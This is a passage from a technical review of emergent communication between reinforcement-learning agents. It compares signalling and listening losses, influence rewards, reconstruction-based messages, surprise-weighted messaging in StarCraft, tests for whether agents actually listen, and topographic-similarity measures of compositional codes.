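| sends symbols at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits | −1 |
| sends the matching symbol 81% of the time | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | −2 |
| perfect code | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | −1 |

The loss favours a code that is right 81% of the time over a perfect code, which it scores no better than random symbols. This makes sense if the loss is only meant to get communication started. Even in the version of the game where box 1 is the favourite, the symbols are worth heeding once they are right more than 40% of the time, so the listener has a clear reason to learn an 81% code. The task reward can then push the speaker towards the perfect code.

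In Grice's terms, the loss encourages informativeness but not relevance. A speaker that saw the prize and a lamp of changing colour could satisfy the loss by reporting the lamp's colour. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that much of what an agent could report is useless for the task.

### A loss for the listener

The listening loss compares what the listener does with what it would do if it had received no messages. The training program runs the listener's network twice on the same history, once with the real messages and once with zeros in their place. It then adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

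$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid x)-\bar\pi(a\mid x')\big| ,$$

where *x* is the listener's history, *x′* is the same history without messages, and π and π̄ are the policies with and without them. The minus sign means that training increases the difference. Eccles and colleagues used this distance because it gave more stable training than the KL divergence. In the box game, a listener that ignores all symbols has a distance of 0. One that opens box 3 with probability 0.7 on symbol 3, and would otherwise open each box equally often, has a distance of 0.9. Certainty raises it to 1.5.

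A listener could maximise the distance without distinguishing between symbols. If it opened box 1 on a blank message and box 2 on every real symbol, the distance would be 2, the highest possible value. To prevent this, Eccles and colleagues also trained the blank-message policy to match the listener's average behaviour when it does receive messages. In this example, the listener would then learn to open box 2 on a blank as well, and the distance would fall to 0. In the digit game, results were worse without this extra training.

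The listening loss removes all earlier messages, not just the latest one, because a listener may act on something it heard many steps ago. A version that removed only the latest message brought no improvement.

An agent learns differently from these two losses than from a reward. With an influence reward, it has to try symbols and gradually repeat those that were rewarded most. An auxiliary loss is a formula applied to the network's own probabilities, so the training program can calculate directly how each weight should change. A reward also encourages an agent to seek out situations where it can get more reward. For instance, agents rewarded for influencing visible neighbours may learn to stay close to them. The signalling and listening losses mainly change how an agent behaves in the situations it meets. Each agent can compute its loss using only its own network and history.

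### Adding digits and finding treasure

Eccles and colleagues tested the losses in the two games from the first section. In the digit game, the listener must name the sum of its own digit and the speaker's. A pair can earn 0.1 on average without communicating, because the listener can guess among the ten equally likely sums that its own digit allows.

Treasure Hunt lasts 500 steps and has four vertical tunnels, with a treasure at the bottom of one. One agent, the finder, moves along a passage just below the tunnels, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. The other agent, the collector, can reach the treasure but has to go down a tunnel to see whether it is there. At every step, each agent can send the other one of five symbols. When the collector gets the treasure, both agents receive a reward of 1 and a new treasure appears in a random tunnel.

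The researchers trained 50 pairs for each setting. They counted a digit run as successful if its final reward exceeded 0.2. For Treasure Hunt, the threshold was 13, the highest final reward in 50 runs without a channel.

| Training | Successful runs, digit game | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, all Treasure Hunt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| with listening loss | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
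| with signalling loss | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| with both losses | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

In the digit game, successful pairs scored well above the threshold, with average rewards of 0.92 for the listening loss, 0.99 for the signalling loss and 0.98 for both. The difference between 98% and 100% of runs is too small to show that the second loss added anything. The plain agents failed to communicate at every entropy bonus the researchers tried, from 0 to 0.3, so too much enforced randomness was not the only cause.

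To see why the losses helped, Eccles and colleagues repeatedly calculated how much each agent could gain by making the best use of the channel while its partner stayed the same. With the task reward alone, neither agent had much to gain at any point in training. With the listening loss, the speaker's possible gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the signalling loss, the order was reversed. This is as expected from the product εδ, because once a loss has raised one of the two terms, the other agent can earn more reward by raising its own, and ordinary reinforcement learning can train it to do so.

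The listening loss loosely resembles the way adults reply to babbling. In both cases, a partner responds before the sounds or symbols mean anything, which gives the speaker a reason to vary them. But adults favour sounds that resemble speech, while the loss only requires the listener to react. Most ways of reacting to meaningless symbols make the listener worse at its task.

In Treasure Hunt, the losses made success more common but improved the quality of the codes less. Successful runs averaged a reward of 14.67 with no added loss, 14.69 with the signalling loss, 14.95 with the listening loss and 15.41 with both.

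Eccles and colleagues examined two of the pairs trained with both losses. In the pair with the median reward, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and spent the rest of the game reporting whether the treasure was there. When it sent one symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel 75% of the time. In the best pair, two symbols tended to indicate tunnels on the right and another indicated the leftmost tunnel, but even this last symbol was correct only 56% of the time. The losses got most pairs to stop babbling, but the agents could still learn a code that covered only part of the problem.

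The researchers then tested whether the collector acted on the symbols. After the first 100 steps, they replaced all the finder's messages with the one symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel, and measured how long the collector took to get there. In the median pair, the average time fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1, and in the best pair it fell from 85.4 to 41.3. This is good evidence of listening, because the researchers changed the messages instead of looking for a correlation. But it covers only two pairs, which the researchers chose by their rewards.

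### Why the influence reward failed

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener. In the digit game, none of 50 runs led to useful communication, although they had tried six weights for the reward, from 0.01 to 10. In Treasure Hunt, they used the version in which the listener calculates its own response and the speaker receives the reward. They saw no significant improvement over agents without the reward.

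Their explanation is that, for a fixed listener, the speaker's most influential behaviour does not depend on what it sees. If the listener obeys every symbol, random messages earn as much influence reward as accurate ones. The speaker therefore has no reason to vary its messages with the digit or the treasure's location, and the listener has nothing to learn from. The signalling loss does give the speaker a reason, because it depends on the speaker's situation.

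This explains why influence might not turn into information, but it doesn't fully explain the digit game, where the speaker seemed unable to gain any influence at all. The previous section's explanation, that a speaker has no influence to build on when the listener ignores it, seems more relevant there. The two problems may well occur together, since uninformative messages give the listener no reason to respond.

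These failures seem to conflict with the results of Jaques and colleagues, whose agents collected more apples when they earned a reward for influential messages. One difference is that agents in the digit game can beat 0.1 only by conveying the speaker's digit. In Cleanup and Harvest, a group can do better in many ways, such as cleaning the river more or picking apples less greedily, and a change in behaviour could help even if the symbol that triggered it carried no information. Without a test using random messages, the scores can't show how much of the gain came from information.

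Whether an agent's movements and symbols come from the same network may also matter. In the apple games they did, so the symbols may have had some content from the start, as in the payoff-table games. The speaker in the digit game only sends a symbol, so it doesn't have this advantage. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the finder in Treasure Hunt also moves and sends symbols from one network, and the influence reward failed there too.

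The influence reward can help in cooperative tasks. In the easier landmark task of van der Heiden and colleagues, where speaker and listener shared a goal, agents with the influence reward did far better than ordinary independent learners. The reward seems to help reliably only when listeners already respond to messages for some other reason. No experiment has tested the signalling and listening losses in the apple games. Eccles and colleagues point out that in games with conflicting interests, both losses could make an agent easier to exploit, because a rival could learn from what the agent reveals or steer it with false messages.

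### When the measure becomes the training objective

Lowe and colleagues warned that agents might exploit measures of communication, and advised researchers to use several. The warning applies especially when a measure becomes a loss or a reward. A speaker trained to have high mutual information between its messages and its situation will probably have it, and a listener trained to react to messages will probably react, so neither result is independent evidence that the agents communicate. In the first section's table, one pair had the highest possible score for both signalling and listening but never won a game, because the listener always opened the box after the correct one.

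The same problem affects some of the evidence for the influence reward. Jaques and colleagues reported high mutual information between one agent's symbols and another's actions, but they had rewarded the speakers for increasing a very similar quantity.

Eccles and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by judging their agents on the task reward, which neither loss changes. Their message-replacement test is also more convincing than a high listening score would have been. The listening loss rewards the collector for reacting to a symbol in any way, so it doesn't explain why the collector went to the tunnel the symbol indicated.

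### Messages learned by reconstruction

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained agents to produce messages without using the task reward or any measure of communication. Each agent trained an autoencoder on its own observations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short description and then tries to rebuild the input from that description. The agent broadcast the description as its message, using ten binary symbols, which allowed 1,024 different messages. The autoencoder's training loss was the squared difference between the original and rebuilt image features.

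The listener had to learn from the task reward what the messages implied for its own actions, without using the speaker's decoder. Different agents could use different messages for the same thing. But each message already depended on what its sender saw, so the listener no longer had to learn a code while the speaker was still searching for one.

Lin and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the photograph game, each of two agents saw a picture from one of ten classes and had to name the class of the other agent's picture. In the door game, two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one, and failed if they opened the blue door first. In the third game, three agents looked for a goal on a grid with obstacles, and Lin and colleagues measured how many steps they took. The results are averages over ten training runs.

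| Training of messages | Photograph game, reward | Door game, reward | Goal search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| no messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| task reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| task reward with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Reconstruction was clearly best in all three games. The signalling and listening losses helped a great deal in the door game but only slightly in the photograph game. Lin and colleagues say these losses needed a lot of tuning for each task, so different settings might have narrowed the gap.

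Another comparison suggests that the losses added little here. In one group, the agents broadcast a compressed version of the features their networks had learned for choosing actions, with no separate training objective for the messages. These agents scored 0.129 and 0.714 in the first two games and took 160.0 steps in the third, almost the same as agents with the losses. The shared features that misled researchers in the payoff-table games can evidently carry useful information when the receiver needs it.

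Some of the gain from reconstruction may not have come from communication. Learning to compress images could have helped the agents interpret their own observations, and none of the comparison groups had an autoencoder without a channel. This can't explain the gain in the photograph game, where an agent learns about its partner's picture only through messages, but it remains possible in the other two games. Lin and colleagues also found that the agent waiting to open the blue door became much more decisive as soon as its partner opened the red one. This fits the idea that it was acting on a message, though they did not test this by replacing the messages.

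### What happened when reward also shaped the messages

To see whether the task reward could improve a code first learned through reconstruction, Lin and colleagues added a network that received the autoencoder's description and learned from the task reward which message to send. Agents with this addition did worse in the photograph and door games and about the same in the goal search. Training for up to a million iterations didn't help, and neither did alternating between the reconstruction and task objectives, with one part of the network frozen while the other learned.

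Lin and colleagues hypothesize that the reward brought back the joint exploration problem, because speaker and listener were again searching for a code at the same time. This explanation can't hold everywhere, since speakers in the digit game learned from the task reward and the signalling loss together and almost always reached a nearly perfect score. But that game lasts a single step, so it is much easier to tell which message led to a reward.

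Other experiments give some support for training messages without the task reward. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, trained each agent to make messages similar if they came from around the same moment of a game and dissimilar if they came from different games. The task reward trained the agent's actions but not its message output. In three cooperative games, this method did better than reconstruction, the listening loss and differentiable inter-agent learning, in which the listener's errors adjust the speaker directly. Adding differentiable learning to either the new method or reconstruction generally made the results worse. Lo and colleagues did not test the signalling loss, because it was not straightforward to extend to their messages, which were continuous numbers.

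*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extended the signalling loss to a continuous setting and tested it in a negotiation game and a sequence-guessing game. Adding the loss usually improved learning, and in one comparison the best results came from training the messages on that loss alone. Learning was unstable in the negotiation game, where agents switched back and forth between useful and useless protocols.

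More recently, Abouelyazid and Hammad (2026) also keep this separation in *SCALE-COMM*, which describes a system for warehouse robots that first learns a shared message space without rewards and only then learns to act. They report better task performance than existing communication methods, and say they chose this design partly because learning messages and learning actions interfere with each other. However, the robots don't explicitly pass messages to one another while working. Training aligns their internal descriptions of similar situations, so the gain may come from better descriptions instead of from communication.

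Because the speaker is trained without the reward, it doesn't learn which details matter. If the speaker in the box game saw the lamp as well as the prize, and the lamp took up more of the image, an autoencoder with only four symbols would probably describe the lamp. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately and may fail when they need to be selective. This may be one reason the score in the photograph game stayed at 0.348, since a description that helps rebuild a picture doesn't have to identify its class. The method also assumes that all the agents cooperate, and it gives a speaker no way to decide that a message isn't worth sending.

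### How researchers test for communication in 2026

Researchers still distinguish signalling from listening, and Garrido-Merchán argues that they must measure both to tell whether a protocol has emerged. Their methods for measuring the two vary widely, and some are open to the objections that Lowe and colleagues raised in 2019.

*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received. This detects correlation, which doesn't establish that the agent used the messages. If two hunters can both see the same prey, one hunter's message may predict the other's movement even though the second hunter ignores the message.

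Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured listening by how much the reward rose when agents could communicate. In a game of hunting for prey, the average reward rose from −2.55 to −1.11. In one case, an agent found the prey and broadcast a message, and another agent, which was blind by design, immediately turned towards the prey. This is only a single case, but the second agent couldn't have been reacting to seeing the prey itself. For signalling, they compared ten messages sent when an agent first saw the prey with ten sent when it hadn't, and found that the messages about the prey were more similar to one another. All the agents used the same message network, so some similarity was to be expected whether or not any agent listened.

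Replacing the message directly shows more clearly whether a receiver uses it. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) tested a receiver in a game where only the message could identify the target. Over 600,000 decisions, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a message shuffled in from elsewhere, and 50% with none. Changing only the message changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. The paper limits its conclusion to this game and notes that the result doesn't show that the symbols mean anything to a human or combine systematically.

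Shuffling the messages and removing them gave the same result in that experiment, but the two tests can differ greatly. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied pairs of language models in which one passes its internal numerical state to the other instead of text. They compared the normal message with no message and with a message the sender had produced for a different problem. On competition mathematics, the normal message raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the message for a different problem raised it by 8.3, so only 6.7 points came from what the sender had worked out about the actual problem. With a larger model, the message for a different problem accounted for 8.1 of the 10 points gained.

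A small overall effect can also be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. On easier arithmetic problems, the channel lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1 point. Messages about the wrong problem lowered it by 6.2 points, and the right content recovered 5.2 of those points. A reader who only compared results with the channel on and off would have concluded that the sender's information produced all of the gain in mathematics and none in arithmetic. The mathematics results come from only 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger one, so the exact split between the effect of the channel and the effect of the content is uncertain.

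Zhang and Emu also measured how much messages changed the receiver's probabilities for the first word of its answer, which is close to what an influence reward measures. On the arithmetic problems, large changes did not reliably come with better answers. On the mathematics problems, accuracy improved even in runs where the changes were small. A sender rewarded for such changes would have had little incentive to send the messages that helped most.

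## Using surprise to decide which messages to send and heed

Many of the agents described so far send a message at every step, even with nothing to report. In a team of five, each agent then receives four messages per step and has to learn from the task reward which ones matter. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Motivated Multi-Agent Communication*, use curiosity to weight the messages. They sum up the usual approach as "Communicate what rewards you" and their own as "Communicate what surprises you". Each agent measures how unfamiliar its current observation is, and messages about unfamiliar observations get more weight.

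Surprise affects only which observations reach an agent's teammates. The agents learn how to act from the team's reward alone, so they have no incentive to seek out novelty.

### Measuring familiarity with a random network

The measure of surprise is random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018). It uses two networks. The target network *f* starts with random weights and never changes, and it turns each observation into a list of meaningless numbers. The predictor network *g* trains on the observations that agents have met and learns to produce the same numbers. The surprise of an observation *o* is the squared distance between the two outputs:

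$$v = \|f(o) - g(o)\|^2 .$$

Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training examples, so a large error is a sign of an unfamiliar observation. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as its share of the training images rose.

Burda and colleagues used this error as a reward to encourage a single agent to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where points are rare, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same algorithm without the reward. A practical advantage for communication is that each agent can calculate the error from its own observation.

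### A threshold for sending and a weight for listening

Each message contains a summary *h* of what the sender has observed, taken from the network that chooses its actions, and the surprise value *v*. An agent sends the message only if *v* is at least some threshold δ. The channel then combines the messages into one, using weights that depend on surprise:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i .$$

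This way of turning values into weights that add up to 1 is called a softmax. Every agent receives the same combined message *c* and uses it, along with its own observation, to choose an action.

Suppose three agents have surprise values of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.65, which sum to 10.69, so the weights are about 0.69, 0.15 and 0.15. The combined message mostly describes what the first agent saw. With a threshold of 1, the other two agents would send nothing.

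### Results in StarCraft

Sun and colleagues tested the method in six battles from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is nearby, and fights alongside its teammates against the game's built-in opponent. They compared the method with QMIX, in which agents train together on a team reward but act on their own observations without communicating. They also compared it with TarMAC, an attention method in which agents learn from the task reward how much weight to give each message.

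The table combines win rates from the journal version, *Learning Attentional and Gated Communication via Curiosity* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), and the 2021 paper's comparison with TarMAC. In these tests the threshold was zero, so the agents sent every message.

| Battle | Wins without messages | Wins with surprise weights | Surprise weights compared with TarMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 58.2% | 70.7% | similar |
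| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 91.5% | 96.0% | similar |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 3.7% | 53.8% | clearly better |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 1.2% | 21.7% | similar |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0.8% | 48.3% | worse |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 82.2% | 86.9% | clearly better |

Weighting messages by surprise worked better than no communication in all six battles. Combining the surprise weights with TarMAC's weights was the best or nearly the best method in every battle. In the journal version, TarMAC's weights made up 60% of the combination and the surprise weights 40%.

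The gains over silent agents are probably smaller than they look, because those agents played badly. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that QMIX, with carefully tuned settings and no messages, won between 90% and 100% of games in each of the six battles. These are the best scores from a separate set of experiments, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show that agents don't need to communicate to win these battles.

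Surprise probably also had little effect when agents sent every message. The surprise values in these experiments must have been tiny, since a threshold of 0.008 blocked more than half of all messages in every battle and a threshold of 1 blocked all of them. If three agents have values of 0.02, 0.005 and 0.005, the softmax gives them weights of 0.337, 0.332 and 0.332. Unless the program enlarged the values first, which the published formulas don't do, the listeners received something close to a plain average. The combined method would then amount to TarMAC with a guaranteed minimum weight for every sender. Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with equal weights, which would have shown whether weighting by surprise made a difference.

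The threshold doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on whether a value is above or below a fixed number. The journal version gives these win rates, with the share of messages sent in brackets:

| Battle | All messages | Threshold 0.005 | Threshold 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines | 70.7% | 76.5% (56.5%) | 77.8% (44.8%) |
| 2 colossi | 96.0% | 95.8% (45.9%) | 98.4% (40.5%) |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots | 53.8% | 65.1% (34.1%) | 54.7% (27.5%) |
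| 6 hydralisks | 21.7% | 29.4% (58.8%) | 27.2% (45.1%) |
| 6 zealots | 48.3% | 47.6% (46.5%) | 39.4% (35.6%) |
| 10 mixed units | 86.9% | 84.8% (35.9%) | 92.4% (27.1%) |

On average, the lower threshold blocked 54% of messages and the higher one 63%, and the average win rate rose slightly with both. The win rate fell substantially only for the six zealots at the higher threshold. With three training runs per setting, differences of a few points mean little, but the agents could evidently do without most of their messages.

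Sun and colleagues argue that this kind of pruning works less well with learned attention than with surprise values. For example, TarMAC might give one message a weight of 0.6 and four others 0.1 each. If a gate then removes those four, training continues as if they had no value. Surprise values come from a separate prediction problem, so pruning doesn't change them.

The results still don't show that the surprising messages were the right ones to keep. If most messages in these battles are redundant, blocking half of them at random might have worked as well. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested random selection on a related problem, in which two agents learned from each other's stored experiences. Sharing random experiences gave no improvement over a single agent, while sharing experiences from unexplored regions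 cut the number of episodes needed by 51%. This supports sharing novel experiences during training, when agents can learn the most from them, but it is weaker evidence about messages that a teammate must act on at once.

### Whether surprising observations are worth sharing

The best argument for sharing surprises is that listeners can assume the usual case. Suppose the prize in the box game is in box 1 nine times out of ten, and in each of the other boxes one time in thirty. The speaker can stay silent when the prize is in box 1 and send a symbol otherwise. A listener that treats silence as "box 1" wins every game, and the speaker sends a symbol in only a tenth of them. In some games, novel events also tend to be important. Burda and colleagues found that their agent's surprise often jumped when it lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object.

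The same rule fails when the prize is equally likely to be in any box. After enough games, the speaker has seen the prize in every box many times, so its surprise is always close to zero. With any fixed threshold, it will eventually stop sending messages, although the listener needs a symbol in every game. Similarly, an experienced StarCraft agent has often seen enemies approach from behind, but its teammates may still need to know about one immediately. Conversely, an oddly shaped rock would surprise the agent, but a message about it wouldn't help its teammates.

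The threshold is hard to choose for the same reason. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the error has no natural unit and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on the details of training. A threshold that blocks half the messages early on may therefore block nearly all of them later.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing the premise directly. Two simulated warehouse robots had to deliver shelves while obstacles changed position every 1,000 steps. Each robot predicted its next observation and sent a compressed description of how the actual observation differed. Surprise therefore determined what a robot sent, not whether it sent a message. The researchers compared these messages with messages learned from the task reward and with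 messages of equal length that combined both kinds. They also tested the trained robots, after a brief period of adaptation, in warehouses with extra delivery points or with shelves closer to the walls.

| Messages | Shelves delivered, original warehouse | Extra delivery points | Shelves near walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.16 | 2.04 | 1.34 |
| learned from task reward | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.33 |
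| surprise only | 2.21 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| both | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

Neither kind of message clearly helped alone, but the two together did in all three warehouses. Lee and colleagues explain that surprise can show what has changed but not whether the change matters for the task, and that the reward-trained part adds this information. Their result fits the StarCraft finding that surprise works best as an addition to learned attention. It counts against the stronger claim in the 2021 paper that intrinsic values are enough to produce efficient communication.

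A more basic problem is that the sender's surprise doesn't measure how much a message would help the listener, who may already know about the surprising event or may have missed a routine one. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges a similar gap. Its agents share experiences whose reward they predicted badly, using the sender's error as a stand-in for the experience's value to the receiver. Infants seem to account for what the listener knows when they point out an object to an adult who did not see it fall.

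In STEAM, an older system of cooperating agents described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, an agent communicates only when the expected benefit to the team exceeds the cost, allowing for the chance that its teammates already have the information. A surprise threshold avoids the need to estimate costs, benefits and other agents' beliefs.

Chuxiong Sun, who was first author on both surprise papers, later considered the listener as well. In *T2MAC*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) value a message by how much it reduces the recipient's uncertainty about what to do, and train agents to send the messages that reduce it most. Suppose the recipient's uncertainty is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a message with uncertainty 0.5 supports the action it already favours. Their rule for combining evidence lowers the recipient's uncertainty to 0.25, so the message is worth 0.25. If the message supports a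 different action, the uncertainty still falls, but only to 0.33. No message can raise the recipient's uncertainty under this rule, so a confident but mistaken message may look valuable.

Agents can also communicate when they disagree. In Kaman's *When to Communicate* (2026), agents exchange messages only when the KL divergence between their beliefs exceeds a fixed threshold. In a hunting game on a 10-by-10 grid, this rule did worse at every threshold tried than a gate that learned when to communicate from the task reward.

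### How far the method avoids the noise problem

As the controllable television showed, a reward for prediction error can trap an agent at a source of randomness. Random network distillation removes one cause of this. Suppose an agent keeps tossing a coin. A network that must predict each toss will always be wrong half the time. The predictor in random network distillation instead receives the result as input and only has to reproduce the target network's output for it. Since there are only two results, it soon learns to do this for both.

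Burda and colleagues saw the difference in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeated some of the agent's actions, so it could never predict which room it would be in. It averaged only 400 points.

A television showing static is harder to deal with, because every picture is new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gave agents in a simple driving task an extra action that froze the car and displayed random observations. Agents rewarded through random network distillation explored 45.5% of the possible situations without this distraction and 28.0% with it. Agents rewarded for a form of learning progress went from 76.5% to 67.0%, a much smaller relative loss. In a maze with one noisy room, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*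 (2025) found that agents using random network distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as agents using the method it studied.

Since Sun and colleagues don't reward surprise, their agents have no reason to go and watch static. But an agent that happens to see some will report it, and the report may crowd out better ones. In the earlier example, the agent with a weight of 0.69 could be the one facing the television. The StarCraft battles can't show how serious this problem is because they contain very little randomness, as *SMACv2* (2022) points out.

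A threshold can also block a message about an observation that really is new. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show that the predictor sometimes imitates the target well even on inputs unlike any it has trained on, which makes the surprise value collapse. Burda and colleagues had not seen this in their test with digits. Jeong and colleagues reduce the problem by replacing the random target network with a random mathematical function whose level of detail they can control.

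### Curiosity about peers without a message channel

Teammates can themselves be a source of noise because their behaviour is hard to predict, especially while they are still learning. Pan, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Wonder Wins Ways*, try to make this behaviour informative for agents that can't send messages and can only watch one another. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they use curiosity as a reward.

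The CERMIC method gives each agent a module that compresses the agent's situation and action into a short description and uses the description to predict what will happen next. The module also records the other agents it has seen, with estimates of their states and relative positions, and uses this record to adjust how much the description retains. The adjustment has more effect when the agent's current inferences about its peers are consistent with its previous inferences and the latest task reward, as measured by mutual information. Early in training, these inferences are unreliable and have little effect.

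The intrinsic reward is meant to be the information gained from each step,

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \sqrt{D\big(p(\Theta \mid \text{past steps and this one})\,\big\|\,p(\Theta \mid \text{past steps})\big)} ,$$

where Θ stands for the module's parameters. Static teaches the module nothing, so it should earn nothing. This resembles the information gain that predicted how long infants looked at a moving shape. However, ordinary neural networks don't keep probabilities for their own parameters, so Pan and colleagues use an approximation: how far the module's description of the situation departs from a fixed bell curve. Whether noise earns a reward then depends on how well the module has learned to leave it out of the description.

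CERMIC performed best or tied for best in 12 of the 15 reported scenarios. In a version of Cleanup, a standard learning algorithm called MAPPO scored 74.2. Adding a curiosity reward that ignored the other agents' intentions lowered this to 71.2, while adding CERMIC raised it to 78.3. In a task where agents balance and move an object together, each agent in a team of eight contributed 17.3 with CERMIC and 12.1 with the other curiosity reward. With randomly behaving boxes added as a distraction, CERMIC's learning curves were steadier than those of other methods.

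These comparisons suggest that attention to peers helps, but the two curiosity methods differ in other ways too. When Pan and colleagues removed the whole part of CERMIC's training that limits and adjusts the description, the Cleanup score fell to 71.5. They did not test removing only the information about peers.

Pan and colleagues compare their agents to children who learn a new game by watching others and working out what they intend. The agents often learned more slowly at first than agents using other methods, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of modelling peers from a limited view. A version with pre-trained components for recognising and modelling other agents learned much faster, but the pre-training used those agents' true states and positions, which an outside observer would not have.

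## Two rewards meant to produce a compositional language

Agents can communicate well using a code that fails on anything new. Suppose a speaker has learned one signal for "red circle" and an unrelated one for "blue square". Neither helps it describe a red square. English speakers don't have this problem because English is compositional: the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Kottur, Moura and colleagues showed in 2017 that agents don't develop compositional languages by default. Most of the languages their agents invented earned almost the maximum reward without being compositional.

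Hazra, Dixit and Sen (2020), in *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence*, proposed two intrinsic rewards to change this. They borrowed the idea that intrinsic motivation drives language development in children, citing Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2006 study, although the learner in that study was a robot dog. In a shorter paper, *Zero-Shot Generalization using Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Emergent Protocols* (2021), they described children's curiosity as the kind of feedback they were trying to reproduce. They last revised the 2020 paper in January 2023, adding harder tests and two more games and reporting lower scores.

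### The grid world

*gComm* (Hazra and Dixit, 2021) describes the simulated world used in most of these experiments. It is a grid of 16 cells containing a few objects, each with a colour, shape, size and weight. The speaker receives an instruction such as "push a red circle" but can't see the grid. The listener moves around the grid and sees every object but isn't given the instruction. The pair earns a reward of 1 if the listener carries out the instruction and 0 otherwise.

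The other objects share the target's colour or shape, so the listener usually needs to know both. It may also need to know the weight, because a heavy object moves only after two pushes or pulls in a row and can look like a light one.

At the start of each round the speaker sends three symbols, or four when weight matters, each chosen from a set of four. This allows one symbol for each thing the listener has to know, such as the task, the colour and the shape. The agents must settle for themselves what each symbol stands for. However, a program first breaks the instruction down into yes-or-no values such as "red" and "circle", so the speaker never has to discover that colour and shape are separate properties. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey by Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), describes an experiment in which agents that received attributes in this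 form developed more compositional languages than agents that received images.

Pairs in this world learn to communicate even without an intrinsic reward. Hazra and Dixit report that in a walking task with five objects, pairs trained on the task alone earned an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.43 when the speaker's symbols never changed and 0.95 when the speaker passed on the instruction itself. For pushing and pulling, the corresponding averages were 0.55, 0.15 and 0.85. The trained speakers therefore conveyed useful information, but less than the listeners could have used.

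### Measuring how compositional a code is

Hazra and colleagues measure compositionality mainly by topographic similarity, the degree to which similar meanings have similar messages. For every pair of meanings, they count the attributes that differ and the fewest symbols they would have to change, add or remove to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these two counts over all pairs.

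As an example, take two colours and two shapes, and two codes that each use two symbols:

| Meaning | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 3 | 1 3 |
| red square | 1 4 | 2 4 |
| blue circle | 2 3 | 2 3 |
| blue square | 2 4 | 1 4 |

In code A, 1 always means red and 2 always means blue. In code B, 1 means red before a 3 but blue before a 4, so it has no meaning of its own. The four meanings form six pairs:

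| Pair of meanings | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, code A | Symbols that differ, code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For code A the two distances are always equal, so the topographic similarity is 1. For code B, both distances average 4/3. Multiplying each pair's two deviations from this average and adding up the products gives −2/3. The squared deviations add up to 4/3 for each distance, so the correlation is

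$$\frac{-2/3}{\sqrt{(4/3)(4/3)}} = -0.5 .$$

Yet both codes give every meaning its own message, so agents could win every round with either.

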